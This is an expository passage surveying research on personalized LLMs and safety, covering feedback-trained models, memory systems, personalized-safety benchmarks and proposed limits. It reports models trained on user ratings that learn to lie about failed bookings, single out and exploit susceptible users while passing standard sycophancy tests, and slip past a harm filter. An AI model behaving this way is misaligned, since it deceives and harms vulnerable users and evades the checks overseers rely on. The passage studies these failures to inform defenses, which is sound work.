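A model that receives information about its users can learn to treat some of them worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed this with simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds, using a method related to DPO that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs. Some of the simulated users wanted support for a harmful habit. Others asked for help with a booking that failed because of a technical error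 they couldn't see.

Within a few rounds, the model began encouraging harmful habits. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users gave worse ratings when they heard about the error. The researchers then repeated the harmful-habits experiment with only 2 percent of users approving of such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from background information in the prompt and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

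An average can hide this kind of harm, just as it can hide poor accuracy for a minority. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain the cues it had learned to respond to.

Williams and colleagues built the susceptible users' approval into their simulation, so the experiment can't show how common such users are or whether real ones would rate answers this way. It does show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit such users if they exist. The researchers note that paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. A personalized model has that information, and the researchers expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separate adapter.

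### Memory and refusals

Personal information can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody has trained the model on feedback or tried to trick it. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models harmful requests from existing safety benchmarks, with and without memories of ordinary conversations about topics like hobbies and work. They tested five memory systems with ten synthetic users. The percentages here show how often the models gave harmful help, according to an automatic detector.

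| Model | Without memory | With memory (range over five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5–29.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1 | 26.8–29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9–24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0–22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4–30.9 |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations, mainly when the memories and the request concerned related subjects. This suggests that the memories made a harmful request look like part of the user's normal life, an effect Guo and colleagues call intent legitimation. When the system checked for this effect before answering, the harm fell and most of the benefit of memory remained. Mem0, which stores more abstract notes, caused the smallest increase in every model except GPT-4o. All five models are older than the leading assistants of October 2026, which may behave differently.

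These results concern memory, but preference tuning could also weaken refusals. If a user regularly chooses compliance over refusal, a reward model fitted to that user will score compliance higher. Risk-averse scoring offers little protection here because it relies on other people's objections, which are missing from a model of one user's preferences.

### When safe advice requires knowing the user

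Withholding all personal information would avoid these failures but cause others. Advice on fasting that is harmless for a healthy adult may be dangerous for someone with an ulcer. *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues, measures this problem with PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in areas such as health, money and relationships. Each scenario is tested with and without a user profile covering attributes such as age, health and emotional state. Across six models, adding the profiles raised the average safety rating from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

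Some of that gain follows from the definition of safety. The rating combines sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the answer fits the user's circumstances, and a model can hardly do well on fit without knowing those circumstances. Because users don't provide complete profiles, the researchers also built an agent that decides what to ask before it answers. It raised ratings by up to 31.6 percent, asking an average of 2.7 questions.

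*Safe for Whom?* (2025) found a smaller benefit when users' prompts contained only a few relevant facts. For highly vulnerable users seeking advice on health or money, these facts raised the safety score from 3 to almost 4 out of 7. Judges who ignored the user's circumstances still rated the same answers about a point higher than judges who considered them. The benefit of context therefore depends on how much the model gets, and a safety test that ignores the user's circumstances can miss the remaining danger. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) similarly argues for judging safety user by user, both in answers to questions and in AI agents' tasks.

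The most realistic evidence comes from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the answers twice, once with only the recent messages and once with a profile drawn from the same person's earlier conversations. Each conversation received the score of its riskiest answer.

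Without the profiles, the judge rated 21 to 26 percent of conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. The profiles raised this share by 13 to 17 points. About one in four conversations that had seemed safe turned out to be unsafe for the person asking, which alone would add 18 to 20 points. Some others must therefore have moved from unsafe to safe, so the profiles didn't simply make the judge rate every conversation as riskier.

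The judge was a language model, not a clinician, and its scores measure risk rather than actual harm. One author identified a specific fault in each of the 128 high-risk conversations in a sample, but this doesn't test whether a clinician would agree. Scoring the same answers with another user's profile, as in SycoDrift, would help show how much of the increase depends on the profile matching the user.

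### Fixed limits and personal choice

An assistant therefore needs to consider a user's ulcer when it judges risk, without letting the user's opinions decide whether it treats a claim as true. In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed a general framework in which governments and providers set fixed limits and users can personalize the assistant within them.

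In the GPT-4o example, a large enough weight on user ratings made the flattering answer win. If the developer first rejected every answer that scored below 0.8 on the main signal, the correction would win whatever the weight. The methods described earlier for steerable policies, which maximize one objective subject to minimum levels of others, could enforce such a minimum.

The tests of personalized safety complicate the idea of a fixed minimum safety score, because the same advice can be safe for one user and unsafe for another. A developer could keep the minimum fixed but let the safety score depend on relevant facts about the user, such as illnesses. The user's tastes would affect only the choice among answers that met the minimum. A separate score for factual accuracy would need no information about the user's identity or opinions.

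Williams and colleagues tested a partial version of this separation. GPT-4o-mini checked each conversation for harm and removed the harmful ones from the training data, however highly the user had rated them. This often reduced harmful behavior, but no version of the filter worked best in every task. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking, which the filter missed. In other tasks, the model learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that had passed the filter. Adding ordinary safety data was less effective than filtering, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A separate safety score therefore protects users only from harm that its judge can recognize, and training tends to produce harmful behavior that the judge misses.

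Other proposals apply when the assistant answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when a question calls for factual correction. Jain and colleagues suggest comparing the personalized answer with one written without any context, which could reveal a verdict that changed only to please the user. But the two answers should also differ when a user with an ulcer asks about fasting, and in that case the assistant should keep the personalized answer.
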